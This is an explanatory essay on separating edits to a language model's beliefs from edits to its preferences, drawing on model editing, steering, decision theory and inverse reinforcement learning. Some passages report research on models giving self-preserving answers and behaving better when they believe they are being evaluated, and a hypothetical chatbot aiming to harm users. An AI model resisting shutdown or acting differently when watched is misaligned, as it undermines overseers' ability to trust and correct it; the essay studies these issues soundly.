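# Separating edits to what a model believes from edits to what it wants

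## What would it mean to change a model's beliefs but not its wants?

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict and produce more text. After its main training, researchers can alter it by rewriting some of its internal numbers, steering its computation while it runs, or training it further on new material. They may try to change what the model believes, so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, or what it wants, so that it stops flattering its users. It is not obvious that an intervention can change one without also changing the other to some extent.

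In this debate, "belief" and "preference" are defined by function and imply nothing about consciousness. A belief represents how things are, a preference ranks or values outcomes, and the two together guide action. The strength of a belief is its credence, a number between 0 and 1. A belief edit aims to change credences without changing what the system values for its own sake, and a preference edit aims to do the reverse.

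### Tools for changing a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while it answers a question. A network's activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model that drive its behaviour, describes a language model as a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running vector of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

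Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, so its effects last. In synthetic document finetuning, for instance, the examples are machine-written texts that all presuppose a claim the researcher wants the model to believe. More surgical methods confine the change to a few layers or neurons. Zhang and colleagues write the objective of such an edit as a sum of two terms:

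$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$$

The first term shrinks as the model approaches the desired new behaviour. The second grows as the model drifts from its old behaviour on a set of examples the editor chose to protect, and λ sets how much that drift counts. The formula protects only what those examples cover, so an editor who fills the set with unrelated geography questions has no guarantee that the model's preferences will stay the same.

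A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. Training the probe does not change the network. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. To find one, they usually run the model on prompts that bring out a trait and on prompts that bring out its opposite, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. They then add the difference v, scaled by a strength α, at some layer, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. This doesn't change the weights, so the model reverts once the addition stops.

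Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how they affect the output. For example, a model might complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle". A researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model no longer gives that answer, then restores the original activations one location at a time. The locations where restoration brings "Seattle" back carry the fact.

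Patching can also change a decision. In a study described in the survey, Ahsan and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with a male-associated one. The model's text switched from "Ms." to "Mr.", and its answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no. This looks like a belief edit, since a patient's sex is a matter of fact. But the answer would have been the same if the patch had also made the model give less weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis, so the answer alone can't show that only a belief changed.

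### Expected utility and the umbrella

Expected utility theory makes that ambiguity exact. It scores each action a by the formula

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)$$

where s runs over the states the world might be in, p(s) is the agent's credence in s, and u(s,a) is a number for how much the agent values what happens if it does a in state s. The agent picks the action with the highest score. Its beliefs are all in p and its preferences are all in u.

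The standard illustration is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose getting wet has a utility of −10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a utility of −1, and nothing else matters. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.05, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.95 × −1 = −0.95 and leaving it has 0.05 × −10 = −0.5, so the walker leaves it at home. Changing either the walker's credence in rain or the utilities could reverse this choice.

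| | Credence in rain | Cost of getting wet | EU of taking | EU of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.05 | 10 | −0.95 | −0.5 | leave |
| Belief changed | 0.2 | 10 | −0.8 | −2 | take |
| Preference changed | 0.05 | 40 | −0.95 | −2 | take |

The walker takes the umbrella if the credence in rain rises above 1/11 (about 0.09) with the original costs, or if the cost of getting wet rises above 19 with the original credence. A neighbour who sees the walker take the umbrella cannot tell whether the credence or the cost changed. More generally, choices alone are often not enough to determine beliefs and preferences separately.

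In this theory, preferences have strengths as well as an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which the chance of rain is 0.6 and the utilities are 10 for walking dry without an umbrella, 5 for walking dry with one, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. Changing the utilities to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So a test that only had a model rank outcomes before and after an edit could miss a change in preference large enough to change what the model does.

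A change in utilities can also be mistaken for a change in preferences. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes a choice. If an edit doubled both of the walker's disutilities, to 20 and 2, the walker would act exactly as before at every credence, so under the theory the walker's preferences would not have changed. Comparing utilities from before and after an edit therefore requires putting them on a common scale first.

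*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied language models acting as agents in a small grid world and found that task-relevant information could remain readable inside the model even while the model acted badly. The paper treats estimating the state of the world, preferring one action to another, and selecting an action as distinct sources of failure. An edit that disrupted only action selection, which the formula leaves out, could therefore produce new behaviour with credences and utilities intact.

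### Terminal and instrumental preferences

A terminal preference is a preference for an outcome for its own sake. An instrumental preference exists only because of beliefs about what something leads to. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and so wants to drive to the supermarket, get into the car, and have the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person no longer has a reason to want the keys, the car or the drive, but still wants chocolate.

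The same essay describes an agent deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. The agent cares only about whether she lives. It believes she has a 0.9 chance with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so it wants to give her the drug. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would want just as strongly to withhold it. Someone who watched only the agent's attitude to penicillin would conclude that its values had completely reversed, although it cares about her survival exactly as much as before.

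A perfect belief edit should therefore change many instrumental preferences. If it changed none, there would be reason to doubt that the new belief was guiding action at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the strength of a rational agent's instrumental desire as increasing with both the strength of the desire behind it and how useful the means appears. A preference edit will also change instrumental preferences, so a change in some of them does not show which kind of edit was made. Many desires are also only partly instrumental. A father may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep. If he comes to believe that he would sleep soundly regardless, his overall desire may weaken even though he loves the child as much as before.

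Changing only a model's beliefs therefore means holding fixed something narrower than what we ordinarily call its wants. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* identify this as the agent's intrinsic utility function, which assigns values only to outcomes described fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about. Any such function is compatible with any set of credences.

The notes illustrate this with a person who cares about being free from pain and being admired. The person assigns 5 to being admired without pain, 1 to being admired in pain, 0 to neither, and −5 to pain without admiration. The utility of being in pain then depends on the credence q that pain would come with admiration, and equals q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−5), or 6q − 5. At q = 0.1 that is −4.4. At q = 0.9 it is 0.4, slightly better than a painless life without admiration. A belief edit that raised q from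 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore make pain much more appealing without changing any of the four basic values. A questionnaire about pain alone would show a drastic change of preference, even though the person would still rate the four full combinations the same way.

### What makes an edit clean

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight language models towards one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness or taking the initiative, and had another model score the resulting text on 67 behaviours. They call the change in the steered behaviour the self-effect and the change in any other behaviour a cross-effect. The same terms can be applied to beliefs and preferences. When an edit is meant to change only a model's beliefs, any change it causes in the model's preferences is a cross-effect, and vice versa.

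On this definition, a belief edit is clean if it changes the target credence, and any others that should change with it, without changing terminal preferences. A preference edit is clean if it changes only terminal preferences and leaves credences as they were. Either kind of edit may change the agent's actions. An agent that predicts its own behavior should revise those predictions when its preferences change, so even an ideal preference edit will alter some of its beliefs about itself. It therefore makes sense to require only that its beliefs about everything else stay the same.

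An edit that does nothing has no cross-effects either, so showing that an edit is clean also requires showing that it has a self-effect. Ong and colleagues could reliably steer only 52 of the 67 behaviours in two of their models, and 47 in the third. A finding of no cross-effect also rules out only effects large enough for the measurement to detect. Their smallest detectable effect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, while the median effect they found was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

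Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs tested showed a significant cross-effect, and the effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. So even if belief edits leave preferences unchanged, preference edits might still change beliefs. Similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in cross-effects, so if a "belief" vector and a "preference" vector point in unrelated directions, that is only weak evidence that either one affects only its target. The behaviours tested were mostly matters of style and conduct, so the percentages don't estimate how often a belief edit changes a preference, but they do make it unwise to assume that a vector changes only what its label names.

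Some systems separate beliefs from desires by design. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that watches an agent move and predicts its destination, using one channel for the agent's beliefs and another for its desires. The experimenters edited the belief channel to mark the agent's real goal as closed and similar places as open, and left the desire channel unchanged. The predicted probability of that goal fell slightly but reliably, especially for agents new to the system. An ordinary language model has no channel labeled as desire, so researchers who edit its beliefs have to measure whether its preferences also changed.

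### Why researchers want clean edits

One reason to change a model's beliefs but not its wants is to remove dangerous knowledge. A developer might want a model that can teach biology but cannot help anyone build a weapon. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining such knowledge to particular weights during training and then deleting those weights, so that a single run yields both a full version and a safer one. Its experiments used Spanish and the biology in Wikipedia as harmless stand-ins, and its method probably gives little protection against a user who supplies the missing information in the prompt. It is also hard to remove only the dangerous knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "concept bleeding", in which standard methods of erasing hazardous knowledge also damage knowledge of closely related, legitimate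 science. An edit can therefore damage beliefs it was not meant to change, even if it leaves the model's wants intact.

Deleting a model's knowledge does not remove a bad goal, because an edit that changes only beliefs leaves goals intact. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* describes a hypothetical chatbot whose developers have scrambled everything it knows about poisonous mushrooms. If the chatbot aimed to harm people, it could still persuade them to forage carelessly, or relearn the facts from a user's question.

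A second motive is therefore to correct a goal without harming competence. The essay cites John Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search": if a network contains a general process that looks for ways to reach a goal, a developer with good enough tools could give that process a new goal and keep the network's knowledge and skill. Present tools are much cruder. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured steering's effects on a model's language, abilities and safety as well as on the targeted behaviour, and found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. On both models it examined, no steering method achieved a better trade-off than asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

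Researchers also want to know how a model would act if it believed something else, especially that it was not being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to suppress models' awareness of being evaluated. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, this barely changed the measured rate of self-preserving answers. Steering to increase that awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, and words that signal such awareness became more common in the model's reasoning. These results suggest that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, provided that the steering vector changed what the model believed about its situation without changing how much it valued its own survival.

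## Can behaviour alone show whether a belief or a preference was changed?

A single choice about an umbrella can't show whether a change occurred in how likely the walker thinks rain is or in how much the walker minds getting wet. Observing more choices may not settle the question. Under several standard theories of choice, even an observer who knew what an agent would choose from every possible menu could explain all those choices with many different pairs of beliefs and preferences. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind are consistent with more than one answer.

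### Rescaling credences and utilities

Expected utility multiplies each credence by a utility, and different pairs of numbers can have the same product. Suppose an observer has found credences p and utilities u that fit all of an agent's choices. Now pick any positive number k(s) for each state s, and define

$$p'(s)=\frac{p(s)\,k(s)}{Z},\qquad u'(s,a)=\frac{u(s,a)}{k(s)}$$

where Z is the sum of p(s)k(s) over all states, which makes the new credences add up to 1. The k(s) cancel in every term of the expected utility:

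$$EU'(a)=\sum_s \frac{p(s)\,k(s)}{Z}\cdot\frac{u(s,a)}{k(s)}=\frac{EU(a)}{Z}$$

Every action's score is multiplied by the same positive factor, so the new pair ranks all actions as the old pair did. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, uses this construction to show that infinitely many sets of credences fit the same choices. The utilities u' are state-dependent, meaning that an outcome's value can depend on the state in which it occurs.

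In the umbrella case, if the credence in rain starts at 0.2 and k is 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for a dry day, Z happens to equal 1, so even the scores stay the same.

| | Credence in rain | Cost of getting wet | Cost of carrying an umbrella on a dry day | EU of taking | EU of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | −0.8 | −2 |
| Second walker | 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −2 |

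The second walker thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, but minds getting soaked less than the first does and minds carrying an umbrella for nothing more. If the second walker's values for all other outcomes in the rain or in the dry are rescaled in the same way, the two walkers will always make the same choices.

The same arithmetic applies to edits. Suppose a walker has a credence in rain of 0.05 and the original costs of 10 and 1, and an editor raises the credence to 0.2. The editor could have produced the same choices by leaving the credence at 0.05 and making everything that happens in the rain matter 4.75 times as much, so that getting wet costs 47.5. Every belief edit can be matched by a preference edit of this kind, as long as the belief edit doesn't move a credence to or from zero.

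### Why bets do not settle it

The usual way to measure a credence is to offer a bet. Suppose a bet pays one pound if it rains, and the first walker values a pound equally in all weathers. With a credence of 0.2, this walker will pay up to 20 pence for the bet, so an observer can infer the credence from the price. But the second walker, whose credence is 0.5, will also pay up to 20 pence if the rescaling applies to money. This walker values a pound four times as much on a dry day as on a wet one, so losing the 20 pence stake on a dry day matters as much as gaining 80 pence on a wet one.

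Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective expected utility, still the standard one, uses a single utility function for outcomes in every state. With that restriction, the credences are unique. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls the restriction a "tacit convention" that the axioms do not imply. The axioms do require an agent's preferences among outcomes to stay consistent from state to state, but the second walker satisfies them too, because more money is still better in the rain, only by less. No pattern of choices could refute the convention, so an observer who relies on it assumes part of the answer.

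Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his professional opinion and asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. He thinks the odds are even, but he would enjoy money half as much if she died. Savage's method therefore gives the operation a 2/3 probability of success. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would never stake anything on her dying, and the method would assign her death a probability of zero. By the same reasoning, a language model edited to care about nothing that follows its own shutdown would bet just like a model edited to be certain that nobody will shut it down.

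Savage's reply to cases like this one was to include the state in the outcome, so that Mr Smith chooses among prizes such as "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that the theory then requires Mr Smith to rank impossible options, including one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Savage's approach would also rule out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists consider it ordinary. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) quotes a letter to the economist Robert Aumann in which Savage called the problem serious and added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

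Consistency tests do not resolve the ambiguity between beliefs and preferences. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes one such test for machine learning models, based on an axiom of Echenique and Saito. The model chooses portfolios of securities at varying prices, where each security pays out in only one state. Its choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some set of probabilities and some concave utility function for money would produce them. But rescaling the probabilities and utilities in each state so that their products stay the same gives other pairs that fit the choices equally well. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) similarly shows that comparisons within a single state cannot distinguish two pairs whose products of probability and utility agree everywhere. *Expected Utility in 3D* adds another source of ambiguity, since the probabilities may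 also depend on the act the agent chooses.

Waiting until the agent learns something does not help either. Suppose both walkers see a sign that is twice as likely on a dry day as on a wet one. The first walker's credence in rain falls from 0.2 to 1/9 and the second's from 0.5 to 1/3. Both still take the umbrella, and the same k still converts one walker into the other. They behave differently only if something sets both credences to the same figure. At a credence of 0.2, the first walker takes the umbrella, while the second, with costs of 4 and 1.6, leaves it at home (an expected utility of −0.8, against −1.28 for taking it). A belief edit that reliably installed a known credence would therefore reveal the utilities, but a researcher could use it this way only if they already knew that it had installed that credence and left the utilities unchanged.

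The economist Jacques Drèze tried to solve this problem by using the agent's power to influence events. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, find that choices do not identify the probabilities when nature alone decides the state. But an agent that can make some states more likely has to compare actions under different sets of probabilities. The factor Z generally differs between these sets, so the rescaling no longer preserves every ranking. If the agent can shift probability among the states in every direction, its choices uniquely identify the set of probabilities it can bring about. With less influence, they identify it only partially.

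An agent's influence over an outcome can distort his bets on it. An archer who stands to win $100 for missing the target may miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to what he thinks of his aim. Many beliefs also concern things the agent can't influence, such as Mr Smith's wife's survival or a date in history. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) disputes the common view that influence is the only remedy and argues that some rivals to expected utility theory are less exposed to the problem.

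### When probability and utility change together

Savage's theory asks an agent to rank gambles that attach any outcome to any state, including gambles in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without such gambles, in which the agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of a proposition is the utility the agent expects if it is true, averaged over the ways it might be true. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) gives theorems on when the theory's utilities and probabilities exist and how far they are unique.

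Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how much freedom this leaves. If P and U represent an agent's preferences, so do

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\big(c\,U(A)+d\big),\qquad U'(A)=\frac{a\,U(A)+b}{c\,U(A)+d}$$

for any constants with ad − bc > 0, as long as cU(A) + d is positive for every proposition A and equals 1 for the proposition that is true in all possible worlds. When c is zero, the probabilities stay put and the utilities only change scale. When c is not zero, both change at once.

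For example, an agent might give good news and bad news a probability of 0.5 each, with utilities of 1 and −1. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the probability of good news rises to 0.75 and its utility falls to 2/3, while the probability of bad news falls to 0.25 and its utility to −2. The expected utility is still zero. The original agent and the new one, who is more optimistic but dreads bad news more, would rank every proposition the same way.

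This ambiguity is more limited than the one in Savage's setting. There, k could be any positive number in any state, whereas here a proposition's probability can be rescaled only by an amount that depends on its utility, so two propositions of equal utility always keep the same relative probability. An edit that changed the relative probability of two propositions the agent finds equally good would therefore show up in its preferences, whatever constants were chosen. If the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit, c has to be zero and the probabilities are unique, so the ambiguity disappears. Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded, so it would be hard to check whether a given agent's preferences are.

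Jeffrey's theory also makes terminal preferences harder to identify. A swim may bring on cramp, and cramp may lead to drowning, so how much someone wants to swim depends on how likely they think each of these is. In Bolker's version, every proposition divides further in this way, so no proposition has a utility that is independent of the agent's credences and that a belief edit should therefore leave unchanged. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might have such utilities, but Bolker's axioms exclude them.

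### Agents that may be irrational

All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their observer knows exactly how the environment works and the agent's whole policy, the mapping from situations to actions, so it has nothing to learn from further observation. The observer's task is to split the policy into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases and errors.

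An observed policy can't rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces that policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy π. Each can be illustrated with a walker who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey.

| Planner | Reward function | What the walker would be like |
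|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants to carry an umbrella under grey skies for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Hates carrying an umbrella and always does what it hates most |

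A more troubling pair of explanations arises because any account of an agent can have both its reward function and its planner reversed, so that the planner pursues the opposite of any reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, leaving the predicted behaviour unchanged. For example, someone who sensibly avoids the rain behaves exactly like someone who longs to get wet but always does what is least likely to achieve it. Now suppose an edit turns a helpful model into a harmful one by making it do exactly what its old planner would have done with the opposite reward. The edited model's behaviour fits a reversed reward with the same planner just as well as it fits a reversed planner with the same reward.

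When many theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

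A realistic account of a person is probably much more complex. It would have to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and even one person's view can change between occasions. This suggests that the policy alone does not determine these details. Favouring simpler explanations would then mean choosing the degenerate pairs over the realistic one.

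Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. It is trivial to prove that every reward function fits the behaviour. The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest possible description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict these claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short to write. They only conjecture that the realistic account is more complex, and their support for this is qualitative. They conclude that an observer must start with "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or as a plausible thing to want. People evidently share many of these assumptions, or they could not agree about each other's motives as often as they do.

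The theorem assumes an observer who sees only the policy. Researchers who edit a neural network can also inspect its weights and activations, and two networks with identical policies may compute them differently. The theorem does not show that such evidence is useless. But it does mean that researchers who call one internal quantity a reward and another a belief must justify those labels with more than the fact that the two together predict behaviour.

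### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Its methods usually avoid the difficulty about planners by assuming a particular planner, for instance that the agent acts optimally, or that it makes random errors but chooses better actions more often. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even then, several reward functions often fit an infinite amount of data equally well. It also points out that this ambiguity matters only for some purposes. If two reward functions differ in a way that never affects the best policy, someone who only wants to find that policy can use either one.

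*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions. For two standard models of an agent that chooses with some randomness, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a combination of two changes. One is potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here s' is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards, and Φ assigns any number to each state. Along a path, the Φ added on entering a state cancels the Φ subtracted on leaving it, so shaping changes when the agent receives its reward without changing which actions are best. The other change, called S'-redistribution, moves reward among the states an action might lead to while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If the observer knows only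 which actions are optimal, a broader class of rewards fits that knowledge.

These results hold fixed the dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explicitly counts the dynamics as part of the model that turns rewards into behaviour. The observer therefore assumes what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions. If those beliefs change, rewards that used to produce the same actions can produce different ones.

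Two agents with different preferences can make the same choice until their beliefs change. Suppose a lottery gives cake half the time and soup half the time. One agent assigns a reward of 2 to cake and 0 to soup, and another assigns 1 to each. Both expect a reward of 1 from the lottery, so both choose a certain reward of 1.5 instead. If both are then persuaded that the lottery gives cake nine times out of ten, the first agent expects 1.8 and chooses the lottery, while the second still expects 1 and takes the certain reward.

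Shaping can have the same effect. Suppose an agent is in a hall with two levers. The left lever opens a room with food, and eating it gives the agent a reward of 1. The right lever opens an empty room. If there is no discounting and Φ is 1 in the room with food and 0 everywhere else, the shaped reward gives 1 for pressing the left lever and 0 for eating. The agent presses left under either reward. If the rooms are then swapped, an agent that wants food switches to the right lever, while an agent that gets a fixed reward for pressing left keeps pressing left.

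*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the point in general terms. A shaped reward that depends only on the state and the action has the form

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a))-\Phi(s)$$

where T(s,a) is the state the action leads to. The old dynamics T are built into the payments. When T changes, the payments stay as they were, and they no longer amount to a harmless shaping of r. If the reward could depend on the state the agent actually reaches, the shaping would adjust along with the dynamics and the equivalence would survive.

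An agent that has come to value a means for its own sake may therefore behave just like one that values the end, until its beliefs about cause and effect change. One way to tell them apart is to tell the agent that someone has swapped the rooms and see which lever it presses. If it presses right, it probably wanted the food, but if it presses left, it may like the lever itself or may not have believed what it was told.

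### What would make the answer unique

Varying the environment can resolve much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh, as reported by Armstrong and Mindermann, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. The first is scale, which is as harmless for rewards as it is for utilities. The second disappears if an experimenter can observe the agent's optimal policy in a class of environments that contains all possible dynamics. In the lever example, two arrangements of the rooms are enough to distinguish an agent that wants food from one that likes the left lever.

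This result recovers preferences by assuming that the agent acts optimally in every environment, which requires it to have true beliefs about each environment's dynamics. If an edit has left the agent with a false belief about the levers, the experimenter will mistake the error for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann add that when agents act suboptimally, observing them in many more tasks may not help.

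Another approach is to tell the agent the probabilities and see what it prefers. Baccelli describes a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler in which Mr Smith ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery states how likely success is, so his answers don't depend on his own opinion of the odds and show how much money is worth to him in each state. Dividing those utilities out of his ordinary choices leaves his credences. The method assumes that his hypothetical preferences agree with the ones he acts on. It also asks him to compare some lotteries with different chances of success, which he could never do in a real choice because he always acts on the beliefs he has. A researcher can easily put such questions to a language model, but doing so requires at least as strong an assumption that its answers match its behaviour.

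Tsakas identifies beliefs by asking about something in which the agent has no stake. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must put his chance of recovery at 0.9. But she would enjoy money more if he were well enough to share it, so her actual estimate could be much lower.

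Suppose he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug in a trial, and a placebo otherwise. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received, so ordinary bets can measure her conditional credences about the drug. Say she puts the probability that he had the drug at 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. The weighted average of these must equal the known 0.5 chance of receiving the drug, so her overall credence in recovery must be 0.25. Her credence that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of getting the placebo gives a 0.1 probability of recovery on the placebo, which is also her credence that he would recover without the trial. Given her insurance choice, a dollar is therefore worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

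The calculation works only if she cares about the drug only for its effect on his health, thinks the placebo makes no difference, accepts the 50% figure, and thinks the drug has some effect. Her choices can test the last condition if the first holds, but they can never confirm the other three. In defence, Tsakas argues that common sense can support such assumptions about a well-chosen side issue much more easily than the assumption that she values money equally whatever happens to her husband.

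One could also ask an agent what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) derives a test of whether the beliefs that language models report are the ones behind their choices. If they are, once an observer knows the reported belief, the rest of the context should not help to predict the action. The paper proves that this restriction still holds for agents who are averse to losses or distort probabilities, but it assumes that the context affects how the agent evaluates its options only through its beliefs. A prompt that changed what the model wanted could therefore make it fail the test even if it had reported its beliefs accurately.

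*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent's beliefs can be recovered from its behaviour when its goals are known. An observer who knows the agent's policy and goals can extract a world model, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can reach, the more accurate this model must be. The result complements planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model.

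An agent's choice between goals should reveal something about its beliefs. Suppose an agent can choose either to make a machine work at least six times in ten attempts or to have it fail at least five times. If it competently picks the easier task, its choice shows which outcome it considers more likely, and repeating the offer with other thresholds narrows down the probability it assigns to the machine working. This is effectively a bet, but instead of Savage's assumption that money is worth the same in every state, it requires that the agent care equally about succeeding at either task.

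The theorem requires a fully observed environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent must also come within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on a large set of simple goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents are not equally good at everything. It therefore builds a separate set of goals around each transition between states, and examines whether strong performance on that set, even over a short horizon, is enough to recover the transition's probability accurately.

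An edit can make an agent fail either requirement. If it plants a false belief, the agent will do badly at goals that depend on that belief, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the part of the world model the researcher most wants to check. The same procedure might still extract the false belief, but only if the agent still pursues the goals it is given. If the edit has made it care less about some of them, its choices will look like evidence of a change in belief that never happened.

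## Must an agent have separate beliefs and preferences at all?

If behaviour fits many pairs of beliefs and preferences, one might hope to find the right pair by looking inside the agent. That assumes there are two things inside to find. Expected utility theory keeps credences in one function and utilities in another, but an agent could choose exactly as the theory recommends without storing either. Some philosophers hold that every agent needs two distinct kinds of state. Others think that one state can do both jobs, or that talk of beliefs and desires describes a whole agent and none of its parts. (Philosophers mostly write "desire" where decision theorists write "preference".)

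### Direction of fit

The view that beliefs and desires are distinct goes back to David Hume, who held that no belief rationally requires a particular desire. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) retells the usual illustration, from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a list of groceries can be either a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the shopping bag, the mistake is in the bag for a shopping list but in the list for an inventory. Philosophers say that the two lists have different directions of fit, and that desires resemble the shopping list and beliefs the inventory.

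In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) uses this contrast to argue that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire. Acting for a reason requires a goal, and a goal is a state that the world has to fit, which makes it a desire. Beliefs guide the action but can't supply the goal. Smith also replaces the metaphor with a difference in how the two states respond to perception. When someone perceives that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose the person to make p true. For example, someone who opens an empty fridge stops believing that there is milk in it but still wants milk.

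*Direction of Fit* notes that the idea is hard to explain without saying what ought to fit what, and that it sounds odd to say the world ought to fit a desire, since some desires ought not to be satisfied. Smith's version avoids "ought", which makes it easier to apply to a machine. A researcher can present evidence against p and see which internal states change. But a stubborn false belief also survives contrary evidence, so a state that persists is a desire only if it pushes the agent towards making p true.

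Even a disposition to act may not be enough to distinguish a desire from a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Dennis Stampe about a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. Out of nerves, he may become disposed to serve that way, although he has no desire to double fault. One reply is that a desire must have the function of bringing about its object, and the player's belief does not have the function of producing double faults.

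### States that do both jobs

Some philosophers have proposed single states, called "besires", that both represent the world and motivate. Smith calls a state with both directions of fit incoherent because, when a person perceives that p is false, the state would have to disappear as a belief would and persist as a desire would. This is right if both directions concern the same proposition, but they can concern different ones. Suppose one state represents that it would be good to help a stranger across the road and also moves the person to help. Seeing that the stranger is still waiting is not evidence against helping being good, so the state does not have to disappear.

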